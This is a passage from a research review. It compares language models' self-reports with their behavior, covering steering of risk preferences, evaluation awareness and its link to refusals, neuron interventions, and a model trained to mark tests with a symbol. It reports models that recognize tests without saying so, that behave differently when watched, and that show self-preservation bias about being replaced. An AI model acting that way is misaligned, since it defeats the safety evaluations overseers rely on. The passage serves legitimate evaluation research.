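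They measured behavior with the card task and the Balloon Analogue Risk Task. In the balloon task, each pump earns money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the player loses whatever that balloon has earned. In both games the model commits to a number in advance. The researchers compared the probability of a number above half the maximum with the probability of a number at or below it:

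score = ln P(more than half) − ln P(half or less)

If a model gives a 30% chance to turning over more than 16 cards, its score is ln(0.3/0.7) ≈ −0.85.

The researchers measured self-report with two questionnaires. The BFI-44 measures the Big Five traits with 44 items, none of which mention risk. The researchers combined the trait scores using a profile of human risk-takers, who tend to be more open and extraverted, and less conscientious, agreeable and neurotic. On the other questionnaire, DOSPERT, respondents rate how likely they would be to do each of 30 risky things, such as betting a day's income at the horse races.

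The nine methods for finding a steering direction fall into four families.

| Family | Methods | What the researchers contrasted |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 2 | Commands or stated intentions to take or avoid risk in the game |
| Own choices | 2 | Game situations in which the model itself tends to choose high or low numbers |
| Risk dispositions | 3 | Descriptions of risk-seeking and cautious people, with no mention of the game |
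| Big Five profiles | 2 | Personality descriptions matching the human risk-taker's profile, with no mention of risk |

The own-choice directions use no description of risk. In one version, the researchers ranked 32 boards of cards by the model's expected number of card turns, then subtracted the average activation on the lower half from the average on the upper half.

They added each direction v, scaled to length 1, at a band of middle layers:

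h → h + ασv

Here σ is the standard deviation of the model's activations along v, so α = 1 shifts the activations by one standard deviation. They ran every test at +α and −α and called the difference between the two scores the *swing*.

Steering changes some models much more than others. On the card task, swings varied ten times as much in Qwen as in Ministral. The researchers therefore also steered each model with eight random directions, and divided every swing by the standard deviation of the random swings for that model and measure. An effect "clears the control" if it is more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average random swing, in the intended direction. The threshold is this high partly because eight directions give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

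### Each kind of direction moves one output

The effects differed according to how the researchers had built the direction. In the table, each test is one method applied to one model and one measure, and the medians are in units of the control standard deviation.

| Family | Behavior tests cleared | Median behavior swing | Median self-report swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 6.9 (BFI-44), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
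| Own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Risk dispositions | 0 of 24 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0 of 16 | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Together, the two families of trait descriptions exceeded the control in 31 of 40 self-report tests and in none of the 40 behavior tests. Steering with them made the models describe themselves as bolder without making them play more boldly. Steering with the own-choice directions made the models play more boldly without making them describe themselves as bolder, so the results form a double dissociation.

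Kocielnik and colleagues raised α in steps from 0.5 to 8 to test whether a stronger intervention would change both self-report and behavior, as it should if both depend on the same variable. The average effect of trait descriptions on behavior never exceeded 1.3 control standard deviations. The effect of own choices on behavior peaked at 108, while their effect on self-report never exceeded 3.4.

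Behavior did shift in some cases at high steering strengths. At α = 2 and above, descriptions of a risk-taker made Qwen *more* cautious on the card task. At α = 3 and above, some trait descriptions made certain models bolder, nearly always on the balloon task. No model shifted in both directions on the same task, and the researchers regard these shifts as side effects of heavy steering.

To check whether the steering was too weak to affect choices, the researchers put the same descriptions into the system prompt. At α = 1, this moved the models about eleven times as much as steering did, but it still affected self-reports much more than behavior. For trait descriptions, such as that of a bold person, behavior made up a median of 15% of the combined effect on behavior and self-report, compared with 51% for task instructions.

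### What the task instructions contain

A direction built from task instructions changed both the model's self-reports and its behavior, so it is the best candidate for a risk disposition that drives both. But one of those instructions was "Flip as many cards as possible", so the direction might push the model toward large numbers, whether or not it changes the model's attitude to risk.

The researchers built twelve control directions to test this. One contrasted "Always turn over many cards" with the same sentence using "few" instead of "many". Others contrasted statements about large and small counts of books, or a rating format with ordinary prose. The "many cards" direction, whose text never mentions risk, shifted behavior on the card task about one and a half times as much as the command to take maximum risks did.

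They then subtracted the components along all twelve controls from each steering vector before using it. Task instructions kept 32% of their behavioral effect (95% interval 18–47%), and own choices kept 74%. The three families that move self-report kept 64–66% of their self-report effects. The 32% depends on the averaging method, and dividing the average remaining effect by the average original effect gives 14%. By either calculation, the remaining behavioral effect of task instructions was too small to exceed the control at any dose.

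For task instructions, subtracting components that made up 5% of the vector's length removed 59% of the behavioral effect. The edit was fairly substantial if the 5% means that the vector's length fell from 1 to 0.95. The subtracted part is at right angles to what remains, so its length would be √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.31.

The lost 68% may not be a shortcut, because taking more risk in both games means choosing a larger number. Removing "many cards" from the vector may therefore remove part of what being bold means in this game, and Kocielnik and colleagues accept that these cues may express part of the intended policy. A game in which the cautious option is the larger number would separate risk from quantity. Until someone tests such a game, the result shows that task instructions change behavior largely through quantity, but not that they carry no information about risk.

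### Separate directions with a shared route

The directions that move self-report differed from those that move behavior, as the account with separate representations predicts. The average absolute cosine between two directions (1 if they lie along the same line, 0 if they are at right angles) was 0.41 higher for pairs that move the same output than for pairs that move different outputs. The researchers tested this difference by reshuffling the labels "moves behavior" and "moves self-report" among seven directions, two with the first label and five with the second. Only 21 labelings are possible, so the p-value can't fall below 1/21 ≈ 0.048. All four models had this minimum p-value, so the agreement among them is better evidence than any of the p-values.

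The researchers also removed from each steering vector everything it shared with the directions that move the other output. The vectors for own choices then kept 92% of their effect on behavior, and those for task instructions kept 97% of their effect on behavior and 102% on self-report.

Editing the steering vector shows what the vector contains, but not what the model needs for steering to change its answer. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, and steering adds 3 to the first. A later layer copies the first coordinate into the second, and the answer depends only on the second. Removing the steering vector's component along the second coordinate changes nothing, because that component of (3, 0) is already zero. But deleting the second coordinate from the residual stream at every layer erases the copy, so steering no longer affects the answer.

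The researchers therefore ran both kinds of removal. For the table below, they removed the other families that change the same output, one at a time when there were several.

| Steering effect | Kept when removed from the vector | Kept when removed at every layer |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions on behavior | 92% | 61% |
| Own choices on behavior | 92% | 40% |
| Risk dispositions on self-report | 72% | 38% |
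| Big Five profiles on self-report | 76% | 32% |

Removal at every layer reduces the effect far more, so directions that differ where they enter the network depend on some of the same processing later. The self-report directions also overlap more than these individual removals suggest. When the researchers subtracted all the other self-report families from the risk-disposition vector at once, it kept only 7% of its effect.

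The shared processing may have little to do with risk. Deleting the twelve control directions at every layer stopped steering from changing self-reports, while deleting twelve random directions did not. Both questionnaires require answering with a digit, and several of the control directions are for numbers and ratings, so steering might change the answers through whatever processing turns an internal state into a number. But deleting the control directions also changed the answers of unsteered models, so it may just have disrupted their ability to answer.

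However, deleting the own-choice directions at every layer cut the effect of task instructions on self-report to 29%. Kocielnik and colleagues report this link between the two outputs without interpreting it. It could come from both outputs using the same machinery to produce numbers, or from a real connection between how the models play and how they describe themselves. Of the three accounts of the gap, the results best support separate representations, at least in the middle layers where the steering is applied, but they don't rule out common processing after that point.

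### Pushing self-report and behavior in opposite directions

If the directions are separate, it should be possible to combine them at will. The researchers took an own-choice direction B, which moves behavior, and a trait-description direction S, which moves self-report, and mixed them:

v = normalize[(1 − β)B + sβS]

B and S both have length 1, and "normalize" rescales the mixture to length 1. The weight β ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The mixture pushes self-report and behavior in the same direction when s = +1 and in opposite directions when s = −1. If B and S are at right angles, β = 0.3 and s = −1 give about 0.92B − 0.39S, which is a strong push toward risky play and a weaker push toward cautious self-description.

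If B and S were the same direction, the mixture with s = −1 would be (1 − 2β)B before rescaling. It would raise both outputs for β below 0.5 and lower both for β above 0.5, so no value of β would move them in opposite directions.

In the experiment, self-report and behavior usually moved in opposite directions. The table shows the share of cases in which they did.

| Model | Mixture pushing them together | Mixture pushing them apart |
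|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 11% | 89% |
| Llama | 7% | 83% |
| Ministral | 1% | 70% |
| OLMo | 25% | 69% |

This is a reversed association, so a single variable with a monotonic effect on each output can't explain it. The models were about as easy to push into reporting caution while playing boldly as into reporting boldness while playing cautiously.

These percentages count only the direction of each change, so a barely measurable drop in self-report counts as much as a large one. The researchers also left out a quarter of the combinations, those that measured Qwen and OLMo with DOSPERT, because the trait descriptions didn't push those scores toward risk. That exclusion is reasonable, since a mixture can't reverse a shift that the trait descriptions didn't cause. With those combinations included, the overall share of mixtures that push the outputs apart falls from 77% to about 71%.

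Raising β from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the rate of opposite movement from 66% to 87% but reduced the behavioral effect on the card task from 42.4 control standard deviations to 8.8.

Own-choice directions generally had little effect on self-reported risk, but some raised it slightly, and the more they raised it, the harder it was to push self-report the other way. The clearest exception was in Ministral, where one direction built from card choices raised the DOSPERT score by 15 control standard deviations. Mixtures using it moved choices and self-report opposite ways only 38% of the time.

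### Do the own-choice directions encode risk?

A direction that represents willingness to take risks should affect risk-taking in more than one game. Directions built from a model's own choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other. A direction built from balloon choices changed the balloon score by 1.63 and the card score by 0.03. The matching one built from card choices changed the card score by 0.85 and the balloon score by 0.12.

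This may be because of how the researchers built the directions. Card boards differ in how many loss cards they contain and in how much the player can win or lose. A model will probably turn over more cards on a good board, so the contrast between its high and low choices is partly a contrast between good boards and bad ones. Steering along that direction could make the rest of the network process a bad board as if it were a good one. The model would then turn over more cards with no change in its attitude to risk, and we would not expect its self-description to change.

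This weakens one half of the double dissociation. The own-choice results show that play can change while self-report doesn't, but the change in play may not be a change in risk-taking. The finding that trait descriptions don't affect play doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't depend on what the own-choice directions encode.

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, found more transfer with a different method. They had Gemma-2-9B-Instruct make 3,000 choices between pairs of gambles over $0, $50 and $100. After each choice, a new gamble replaced the rejected one, so the gambles that stayed most often indicated the model's preferences. They then used regression to find the activation directions that best predicted those preferences. Steering with these directions changed the model's choices between other gambles and sure payments. It also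 changed how risky the model rated 150 real activities and how it wrote about them. A direction built by contrasting words such as "danger" and "safety" had little effect on choices, which fits the finding that descriptions don't affect behavior.

Zhu and colleagues' result is less of a counterexample than it first appears. The new gambles resembled the original ones much more than pumping a balloon resembles turning over cards. They computed a separate direction at each layer and used the one that worked best, which was at layer 8 for the activity ratings and layer 39 for choices, so no single direction was best for both. Also, rating bungee jumping as dangerous describes the activity, not the model, which may give the same rating whether or not it would describe itself as willing to jump.

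Other evidence suggests that some models do behave consistently across games. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compared models with people on identical tasks and found that the models clustered in a narrow part of the human range. People's scores on different risk questionnaires agree with one another, but their behavior in one risk game only weakly matches their behavior in other games or their questionnaire scores. It is therefore unclear how consistently even someone with a genuine taste for risk should be expected to behave across games.

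### Small models, single decisions and larger models

In the balloon task, the four models rarely replied with a bare number, so the scores are based on only about 4% of the probability the models assigned to possible replies. Comparisons within that task are still meaningful, but they may not match what the models would write. Dividing by the spread of random effects made the models more comparable on every measure except DOSPERT, where it made them less comparable, so the very large effect of task instructions on DOSPERT is one of the least reliable results in the study. Each game also involves only one decision, whereas an AI agent managing money would make many and see the results as it went.

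The study covers one trait in four fairly small models, and the link between self-description and behavior may differ in models trained differently. Claude 4.5 Haiku's self-reports did predict its behavior across sessions, and models fine-tuned on risky choices describe themselves as risk-seeking.

Larger recent models may also handle risk differently. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure payment, and measured the payment at which each model switched. GPT-4.1 switched at about 7.6 tokens, which is cautious, since the gamble is worth 10 on average. GPT-5.6 switched at about 9.5, which counts as neutral because the test varied the payment in one-token steps. Rewording the question barely changed its answer. The researchers think newer models increasingly calculate the expected value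 and choose the larger number. Earlier models came closer to neutral when they could write out their reasoning, which supports this explanation.

If a model chooses by arithmetic in games with stated odds, such as the card task, its choices may not reflect any disposition that a self-report like "I am cautious" could describe. In the balloon task, the player doesn't know when the balloon will burst, so a study of newer models might find a link between self-report and behavior in one task and not the other.

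Arithmetic can't be the full explanation, however. When Mikaelson and colleagues raised the average value of a gamble from $10 to $10 million, Claude Opus 5 went from giving up about 5% of that value for certainty to giving up about 15%. GPT-5.6 went from risk-neutral to giving up about 8%. Qwen3-8B, which is close in size to the models in the steering study, stayed within 4% of neutral throughout. A questionnaire that predicted a frontier model's choices at low stakes could therefore fail at high stakes, and steering experiments on small models would not reveal this.

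## Saying that this is a test and refusing requests

Before releasing a model, developers send it harmful requests and count how many it refuses. The count is only useful if the model would treat real users the same way, and it might not if it can tell that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. It is *verbalized* if the model mentions it, usually in its written reasoning ("This appears to be a test"), and *unverbalized* if it doesn't.

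Here the report is the model's statement that it is being tested, and the behavior is its refusal. Evaluators can check this statement more easily than a self-description such as "I tend to take risks", because they know which conversations are tests. It is harder to interpret a model's failure to mention a test, because the model may be unaware of the test or aware of it without saying so.

### Why evaluators count mentions, and how the count can mislead

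Evaluators usually have a second language model read the tested model's reasoning and flag any suspicion of a test. If there are many flags, evaluators may decide not to give an assessment. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research, which tests models for misalignment, received early versions of the model in January 2026. Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo expected to learn little without substantial further experiments and gave no formal assessment.

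The same document contains results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that spent three working days testing whether an early version of the model would sabotage AI safety research. The Institute later confirmed that the results appeared representative of the released version.

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a test unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
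| Identifies a single test conversation when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Picks the test out of two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned tests about a fifth as often as Opus 4.5, but identified them more than three times as often when asked. An evaluator who saw only the first row would conclude that the newer model was less aware of tests. Anthropic found a similar pattern in its own analysis and described the model as "not consistently forthright about this awareness".

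The rise from 12.5% to 45.5% probably overstates how much better Opus 4.6 is at telling tests from real use. A model that answers "test" more readily will identify more tests even if it is no better at telling them apart from real use. Asking which of two conversations is a test avoids this problem, because exactly one of them is, and on that question the score rose only from 72% to 80%. Under the standard model in signal detection theory (two bell curves of equal width), that improvement would raise 12.5% to about 22% if the threshold for saying "test" stayed the same. The rest of the rise would come from a lower threshold. So Opus 4.6 seems to have become more willing to call a conversation a test when asked, while bringing it up less often unprompted.

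*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's answer to a separate question doesn't show whether it recognized the test during the original task. The question may prompt a comparison that the model hadn't made, much as asking about a line's length brought the number into the J-space. The share of tests that Opus 4.6 recognized while working is therefore unknown, though it plausibly lies between 2.3% and 45.5%.

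Mentions also depend on the scenario. Apollo saw many of them in early versions of the same model that mentioned tests in only 2.3% of the Institute's conversations. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most open-weight models almost never mention a test in scenarios that tempt an AI agent to misbehave, and that the plausibility of the task matters more than the realism of the setting. Chance affects mentions too. Aranguri's *Logits as a New Monitor for Evaluation Awareness* measures how likely a model is to mention a test instead of waiting for it to do so. In those experiments, 100 attempts produced at least one mention about 97% of the time, so one response without a mention is weak evidence that the model would never mention the test.

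### Recognition in the activations

Researchers can also look inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for six open-weight models from 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They measured each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The AUC exceeded 0.7 at one or more layers in every model.

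But the probe's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test in its response. The highest rank correlation in any model, at any layer, was 0.19, in Qwen3-32B. At least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no hint of awareness, and with so few mentions, even a perfect ranking could not produce a correlation near 1. For Qwen3-32B, the highest possible correlation was about 0.39. The best random direction reached 0.13, which is stronger evidence against the probe than the low correlation alone.

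Steering with the probe's direction nevertheless made the models talk about tests more. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average score for verbalized awareness rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model. However, the direction's ordinary variation from prompt to prompt doesn't explain when the models mention tests.

### Neurons that respond when a model mentions a test

If steering makes a model both mention tests less and refuse less, awareness of being tested may have been causing the refusals, or the steering direction may overlap with whatever produces refusals directly. To separate these possibilities, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, intervened on individual neurons, mostly in the reasoning model QwQ-32B.

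Each layer of a transformer contains a block of neurons, whose combined output is

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

where a is a neuron's activation, which changes from token to token, and w is a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion. QwQ-32B has about 1.77 million such neurons.

Feng and colleagues collected reasoning in which the model suspected a test and compared each neuron's activation in the suspicious sentences with its activation in the rest of the same reasoning:

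d = (mean in suspicious sentences − mean elsewhere) / standard deviation

They ranked neurons by the absolute value of d, then fixed the top neurons at their "elsewhere" average for every token of the prompt, reasoning and answer. For example, a neuron that averages 0.9 in suspicious sentences and 0.3 elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 0.5, would have a d of 1.2 and be held at 0.3. It would still make its usual contribution, but its activation would no longer vary with the text. As a control, they fixed equal numbers of low-ranked neurons, chosen at random from the same layers, at their own averages.

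In the main experiments, fixing 5,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, reduced verbalized awareness to at most 1.4% of responses for every combination of model and benchmark. Before the change, the rate ranged from 12.6% to 51.8%. The experiments included three versions of another model, OLMo 3, each with its own ranking of neurons. Fixing random neurons had little effect. Scores on science questions, mathematics and instruction-following did not fall much, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the reduction.

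To test whether the intervention weakened recognition itself or only the model's statements about it, Feng and colleagues built a probe. They gave QwQ-32B texts followed once by the answer "testing" and once by the answer "deployment", regardless of which was true, and took the average difference in activations between the two answers. They then applied the probe to the same text with and without the intervention. On passages in which the model had voiced suspicion, fixing 30,000 neurons lowered the probe's score by 4.1, compared with 0.5 for random neurons. On prompts alone, before any reasoning, the figures were 2.0 and 1.1, so fixing 30,000 random neurons produced over half the effect. Because the probe reads activations just before the last layer and was built from the contrast between two supplied answers, it may partly track the answer "testing" itself, which is closer to the model's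 report than to silent recognition.

### Fewer refusals where no one mentioned a test

The intervention also made QwQ-32B refuse less often, possibly because the model's answer depends on the reasoning it has already written, and removing "this might be a test" from that reasoning takes away a reason for caution.

To check this, Feng and colleagues kept only the harmful requests, about 400 in each of three runs, for which QwQ-32B mentioned no test either normally or with its neurons fixed. Fixing 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing random neurons lowered it only to 54.5%. These responses contained no remarks about a test to remove, so fixing the neurons must have reduced refusals in some other way.

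Two other explanations remain. The intervention might weaken unverbalized awareness, which would make the model less careful. Or the neurons might promote refusal directly, because their vectors w point partly along the direction that mediates refusal.

The direct route is the easier one to isolate. Feng and colleagues found a refusal direction at each layer by subtracting average activations on requests the model usually fulfills from those on requests it usually refuses. They then repeated the intervention without letting it change the output along that direction. If o is the block's normal output, Δ is the change caused by fixing the neurons, and r is the refusal direction with length 1, the new output is

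o + Δ − (Δ·r)r

This applies the ablation formula to the change instead of the residual stream. For example, if r = (1, 0) and fixing the neurons changes the output by (−2, 3), the adjusted intervention changes it by (0, 3). The adjusted intervention still suppressed talk of tests, so any refusals it restored must have depended on what the neurons write along r.

With 10,000 neurons fixed, refusals fell from 59.7% to 54.0%. Preserving the refusal component raised them to 57.3%, so the direct route accounts for 3.3 of the 5.7 percentage points lost. Feng and colleagues divided the remaining 2.4 points according to whether the model had mentioned a test before the intervention. The table gives each route's share of the total fall, with 95% intervals.

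| Neurons fixed | Fall in refusals | Missing text about tests | Other internal change | Direct write to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.1 points | 10% (−9 to 31) | 39% (−7 to 87) | 51% (0 to 97) |
| 10,000 | 5.7 points | 4% (−6 to 12) | 39% (16 to 62) | 57% (35 to 83) |
| 20,000 | 9.3 points | 5% (−2 to 11) | 47% (32 to 63) | 48% (31 to 64) |

"Other internal change" includes any weakening of unverbalized awareness along with everything else the neurons do, so it is an upper limit on the role of that awareness in responses that never mentioned a test. The size of the direct route depends on how researchers define the refusal direction. When Feng and colleagues used a single direction from layer 44 at every layer, its share became 35% for 10,000 neurons and 55% for 20,000.

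The missing text accounts for a small share of the fall in refusals partly because the model mentioned a test in only 108 of 1,320 responses (about 8%). With 10,000 neurons fixed, its 4% share means that refusals fell by about 2.8 points within those responses. In the other 92%, which had no such text to lose, "other internal change" lowered refusals by about 2.4 points. The similar drops suggest that the text itself adds little, although the intervals are wide. On a benchmark where half the responses mention a test, the same effect per response would account for a much larger share.

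Feng and colleagues also took the 108 responses that mentioned a test, kept the reasoning up to the end of the first such sentence, and fixed the neurons only for what followed. This lowered the refusal rate, which was about 96% without the intervention, by at most 2.2 percentage points. Once the model has written that it suspects a test, that text may keep it refusing even when the neurons can't respond. But the requests that arouse suspicion may also be the most blatantly harmful ones, and a refusal rate this close to 100% makes small effects hard to see.

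### The dissociation depends on the dose

Fixing only 1,000 neurons sharply reduced mentions of tests but barely changed refusals. In the cases that didn't mention a test, the refusal rate changed by 0.1 points with 1,000 neurons fixed, then fell by 3.1 points with 5,000, 5.5 with 10,000 and 10.1 with 30,000. An experimenter who stopped at 1,000 would have reported a dissociation, while one who tried only 20,000 would have concluded that mentioning tests and refusing are linked.

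This resembles the two-coordinate example, in which a small push changed only the report and a larger one also changed the behavior. But here a larger dose means more neurons, and the added ones may do different things. Feng and colleagues counted the neurons whose vectors aligned strongly with the refusal direction and found 6 among the top 1,000 and 111 among the top 30,000, compared with roughly 27 in a random set of 30,000. So the larger sets may contain some neurons for talk of tests and others for refusal. Feng and colleagues conclude that the same neurons carry both, but their evidence supports this better for the sets than for individual neurons.

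They also compared their method with steering along the same kind of direction that Heidari and colleagues used. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, steering away from evaluation awareness lowered refusals from 31.0% to 23.1%. Mentions of tests fell only from 14.0% to 11.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Fixing 10,000 neurons lowered refusals by nearly the same amount, to 22.3%, but lowered mentions of tests much further, to 1.5%.

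A single variable can't easily explain both mentions of testing and refusals. Fixing 1,000 neurons left fewer mentions than steering did, but more refusals. If one variable raised both, the condition with fewer mentions should also have had fewer refusals. Fixing 10,000 neurons lowered both. Mentions and refusals therefore moved in opposite directions in one comparison and in the same direction in the other, which is a reversed association like the one between reported and enacted risk. This argument assumes that each intervention shifts the variable similarly across tasks, but an average can combine very different effects on different requests.

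### Why other experiments disagree

Two papers from May 2026 have titles that nearly contradict each other. Knecht and colleagues wrote *Evaluation awareness in language models has limited effect on behaviour*, and Aranguri and Bloom wrote *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, which the interpretability company Goodfire published. Hua and colleagues intervened on the activations instead of the text, as did Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026).

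| Study | Models | What the researchers did | Effect on behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knecht and colleagues | Open-weight reasoning models | Added or removed mentions of tests in the reasoning | Small at most |
| Aranguri and Bloom | Several open-weight models | Compared responses with and without mentions, and edited the reasoning | More refusals and higher safety scores with mentions |
| Hua and colleagues | A model trained to write code differently in tests | Steered toward deployment | Less test behavior, even with a cue that it was a test |
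| Migliarini and colleagues | Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B and Qwen3-30B-Thinking | Steered away from awareness and toward it | In Nemotron, no change one way and a large change the other |

Mentions of a test can easily correlate with refusals even if the text has no effect, since whatever makes a model suspicious may also make it refuse. That would reconcile part of Aranguri and Bloom's evidence with Knecht and colleagues' result, but not all of it, because both teams also changed the reasoning itself. The small share that Feng and colleagues attribute to the missing text is also consistent with a shared cause.

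The kind of test a model suspects may explain more. A model can suspect a test of its abilities ("the user is testing my ability to follow instructions") or of its safety ("the user is testing my boundaries"). In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it suspected an ability test than when it suspected a safety test. If suspecting a safety test raised refusals by 15 points and suspecting an ability test lowered them by 15, a benchmark that produced both suspicions equally often would show no average effect, while one that produced mostly safety suspicions would show a large increase in refusals.

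Models also differ in what they do after recognizing a test. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem steered several open-weight models toward and away from test awareness. The effect on safety-related behavior varied in both size and direction. Some models may comply more readily in a test because nothing real seems to be at stake.

Hua and colleagues trained their model to use type hints (labels for the kinds of data in a Python program) when it believed it was being tested, so this behavior depends on recognizing a test by design. Their success shows that steering can change behavior that depends on such recognition, but not that refusals in ordinary models depend on it. Even models of this type can behave differently in tests without mentioning a test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams removed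 every detected mention of a test and still found type hints more often in tests than in deployment, by 7.0 points in one model and 65.3 in another. *Measuring Non-Verbalised Eval Awareness* reports that, without intervention, these models mention nearly all the awareness they act on, but that substantial unverbalized awareness appeared when they had to answer without reasoning first.

Migliarini and colleagues tested models for self-preservation bias. They gave each model benchmark scores for two AI systems and asked whether the newer one should replace the older one. Each model answered once as the older system and once as the newer one. A model shows the bias if it recommends keeping the older system when answering as that system but replacing it when answering as the newer one. If awareness of the test were suppressing this bias, steering the model away from that awareness should increase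 it.

Steering Nemotron away from test awareness barely changed the bias, which went from 56.7% of scenarios to 56.2%. Steering toward awareness reduced it to 39.9%. This asymmetry may be a floor effect, since Nemotron mentioned tests in only 0.8% of its outputs before steering and may have had little awareness to remove. Steering toward awareness raised mentions to 5.2%, which is too few to account for the drop in bias. Each scenario uses two outputs, so an extra 4.4% of outputs could affect at most about 9% of scenarios, but the bias fell by nearly 17 points. Either the steering changed the behavior mostly without the model mentioning tests, or the keyword search missed many mentions. In Qwen3-30B-Thinking, steering in either direction lowered the bias, but the score varied too much between runs to conclude much from this.

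Suppression had larger effects in experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic steered against features related to "fake or suspicious content", the model mentioned tests less and showed more misaligned behavior, according to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. In the J-space experiments, ablating concepts related to recognizing a test also made the model behave worse. Neither result shows how much of the change was due to the model recognizing tests less, since the directions could affect misbehavior in other ways, as Feng and colleagues found for refusal.

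The wording of a prompt may predict behavior better than the model's reasoning does. *Eval-Related Prompt Cues Predicted Refusal Shifts* found that, in 32,000 responses from six models, cues in the prompt predicted changes in refusal more reliably than mentions of a test did. Together, these results suggest that a remark about a test often accompanies a change in behavior without causing most of it. It is unclear how far this holds for current frontier models, because most of the experiments that distinguish correlation from causation used much smaller models.

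### A model that marks tests with a symbol

Researchers studying unverbalized awareness need to know when it is present, but the model's output doesn't mention it. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognized a test, while rarely discussing tests in its reasoning. They did this by training it on synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that behaves this way.

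The next table compares what the original model mentioned with how often the trained model used the symbol. MMLU consists of exam questions, HarmBench of harmful requests, and WildChat of real conversations with users.

| Prompts | Original model mentions an exam-like question | Original model mentions a test of its intentions | Symbol | Symbol when told it is a test | Symbol when told it is not |
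|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 34.5% | 0% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| HarmBench | 0.5% | 14.0% | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0% |
| WildChat | 7.5% | 9.5% | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

The last two columns are good evidence that the symbol is related to tests, because one sentence in the system prompt can switch it on or off. Without such a sentence, it mostly depends on the format of the question. Across 3,176 prompts, the symbol appeared more often where the original model had remarked on an exam-like question (a rank correlation of 0.42), but slightly less often where the model had suspected a test of its intentions (−0.09). The symbol is therefore a poor guide to suspicion about harmful requests, the kind most relevant to refusal. In tasks with tools, the symbol stayed rare even when the system prompt announced a test.

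Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations that precede it. They used ten probes, 22 readouts based on the J-lens, and *activation oracles*, which are copies of a model trained to answer plain-language questions about an activation, such as whether the model believes it is in a test. All the methods came from the original model, so none used information about what the symbol meant. The table shows the AUC on four sets of prompts for the best version of each method when applied to the activations just before the reasoning begins.

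| Prompts | Probe | J-lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench (tasks with cues to testing) | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers (prompts meant to arouse suspicion) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

No method worked reliably, and on Triggers all three were close to guessing. These figures also somewhat overstate performance, since Donnelly and colleagues chose the best of many versions after seeing the results. On BBH, whether a prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" was alone enough to predict the symbol with an AUC of 0.97, better than any of the three methods.

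The methods may not be entirely at fault. Training could have taught the model to produce the symbol in response to exam-like formatting, without using whatever the original model uses to recognize a test. The concept the methods are meant to detect would then have little effect on most of the symbol's appearances. The effect of the system prompt is evidence against the symbol depending on formatting alone, but it could depend more on formatting for some prompts and more on the concept for others.

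One direction from the original model, built from the same 16 pairs of prompts that Heidari and colleagues used, hardly predicted when the symbol would appear, but steering with it strongly changed how often the symbol appeared. As a probe, the direction had a median AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing. Steering with it raised the symbol's rate on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering the other way lowered the rate to 0.2%. On WildChat, steering moved the rate from 14.8% up to 37.5% or down to 0.9%.

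## Stating confidence and declining to answer

A model that is unsure of an answer can say so, or it can decline to answer. The first is a report, and the second is a behavior that researchers call *abstention*. It is natural to assume that a model abstains when the confidence it would state is too low, but that runs together three different things:

- *Stated confidence* is what the model says when asked how likely its answer is to be right, either as a number or as a phrase such as "almost certain".
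- *Answer probability* is the probability the network gives to that answer as its next output. The model doesn't mention it. Researchers read it from the output scores.
- The *abstention signal* is whatever in the activations decides between answering and declining. Researchers have to infer it from the model's choices.

Raw answer probabilities tend to be too extreme, so researchers calibrate them by dividing the output scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. If two options' scores differ by 4, the higher-scoring option gets a probability of 98%. Dividing the scores by 4 first lowers that to 73%. Researchers choose the constant using a separate set of questions, so that answers given a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time.

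### The same questions in four phases

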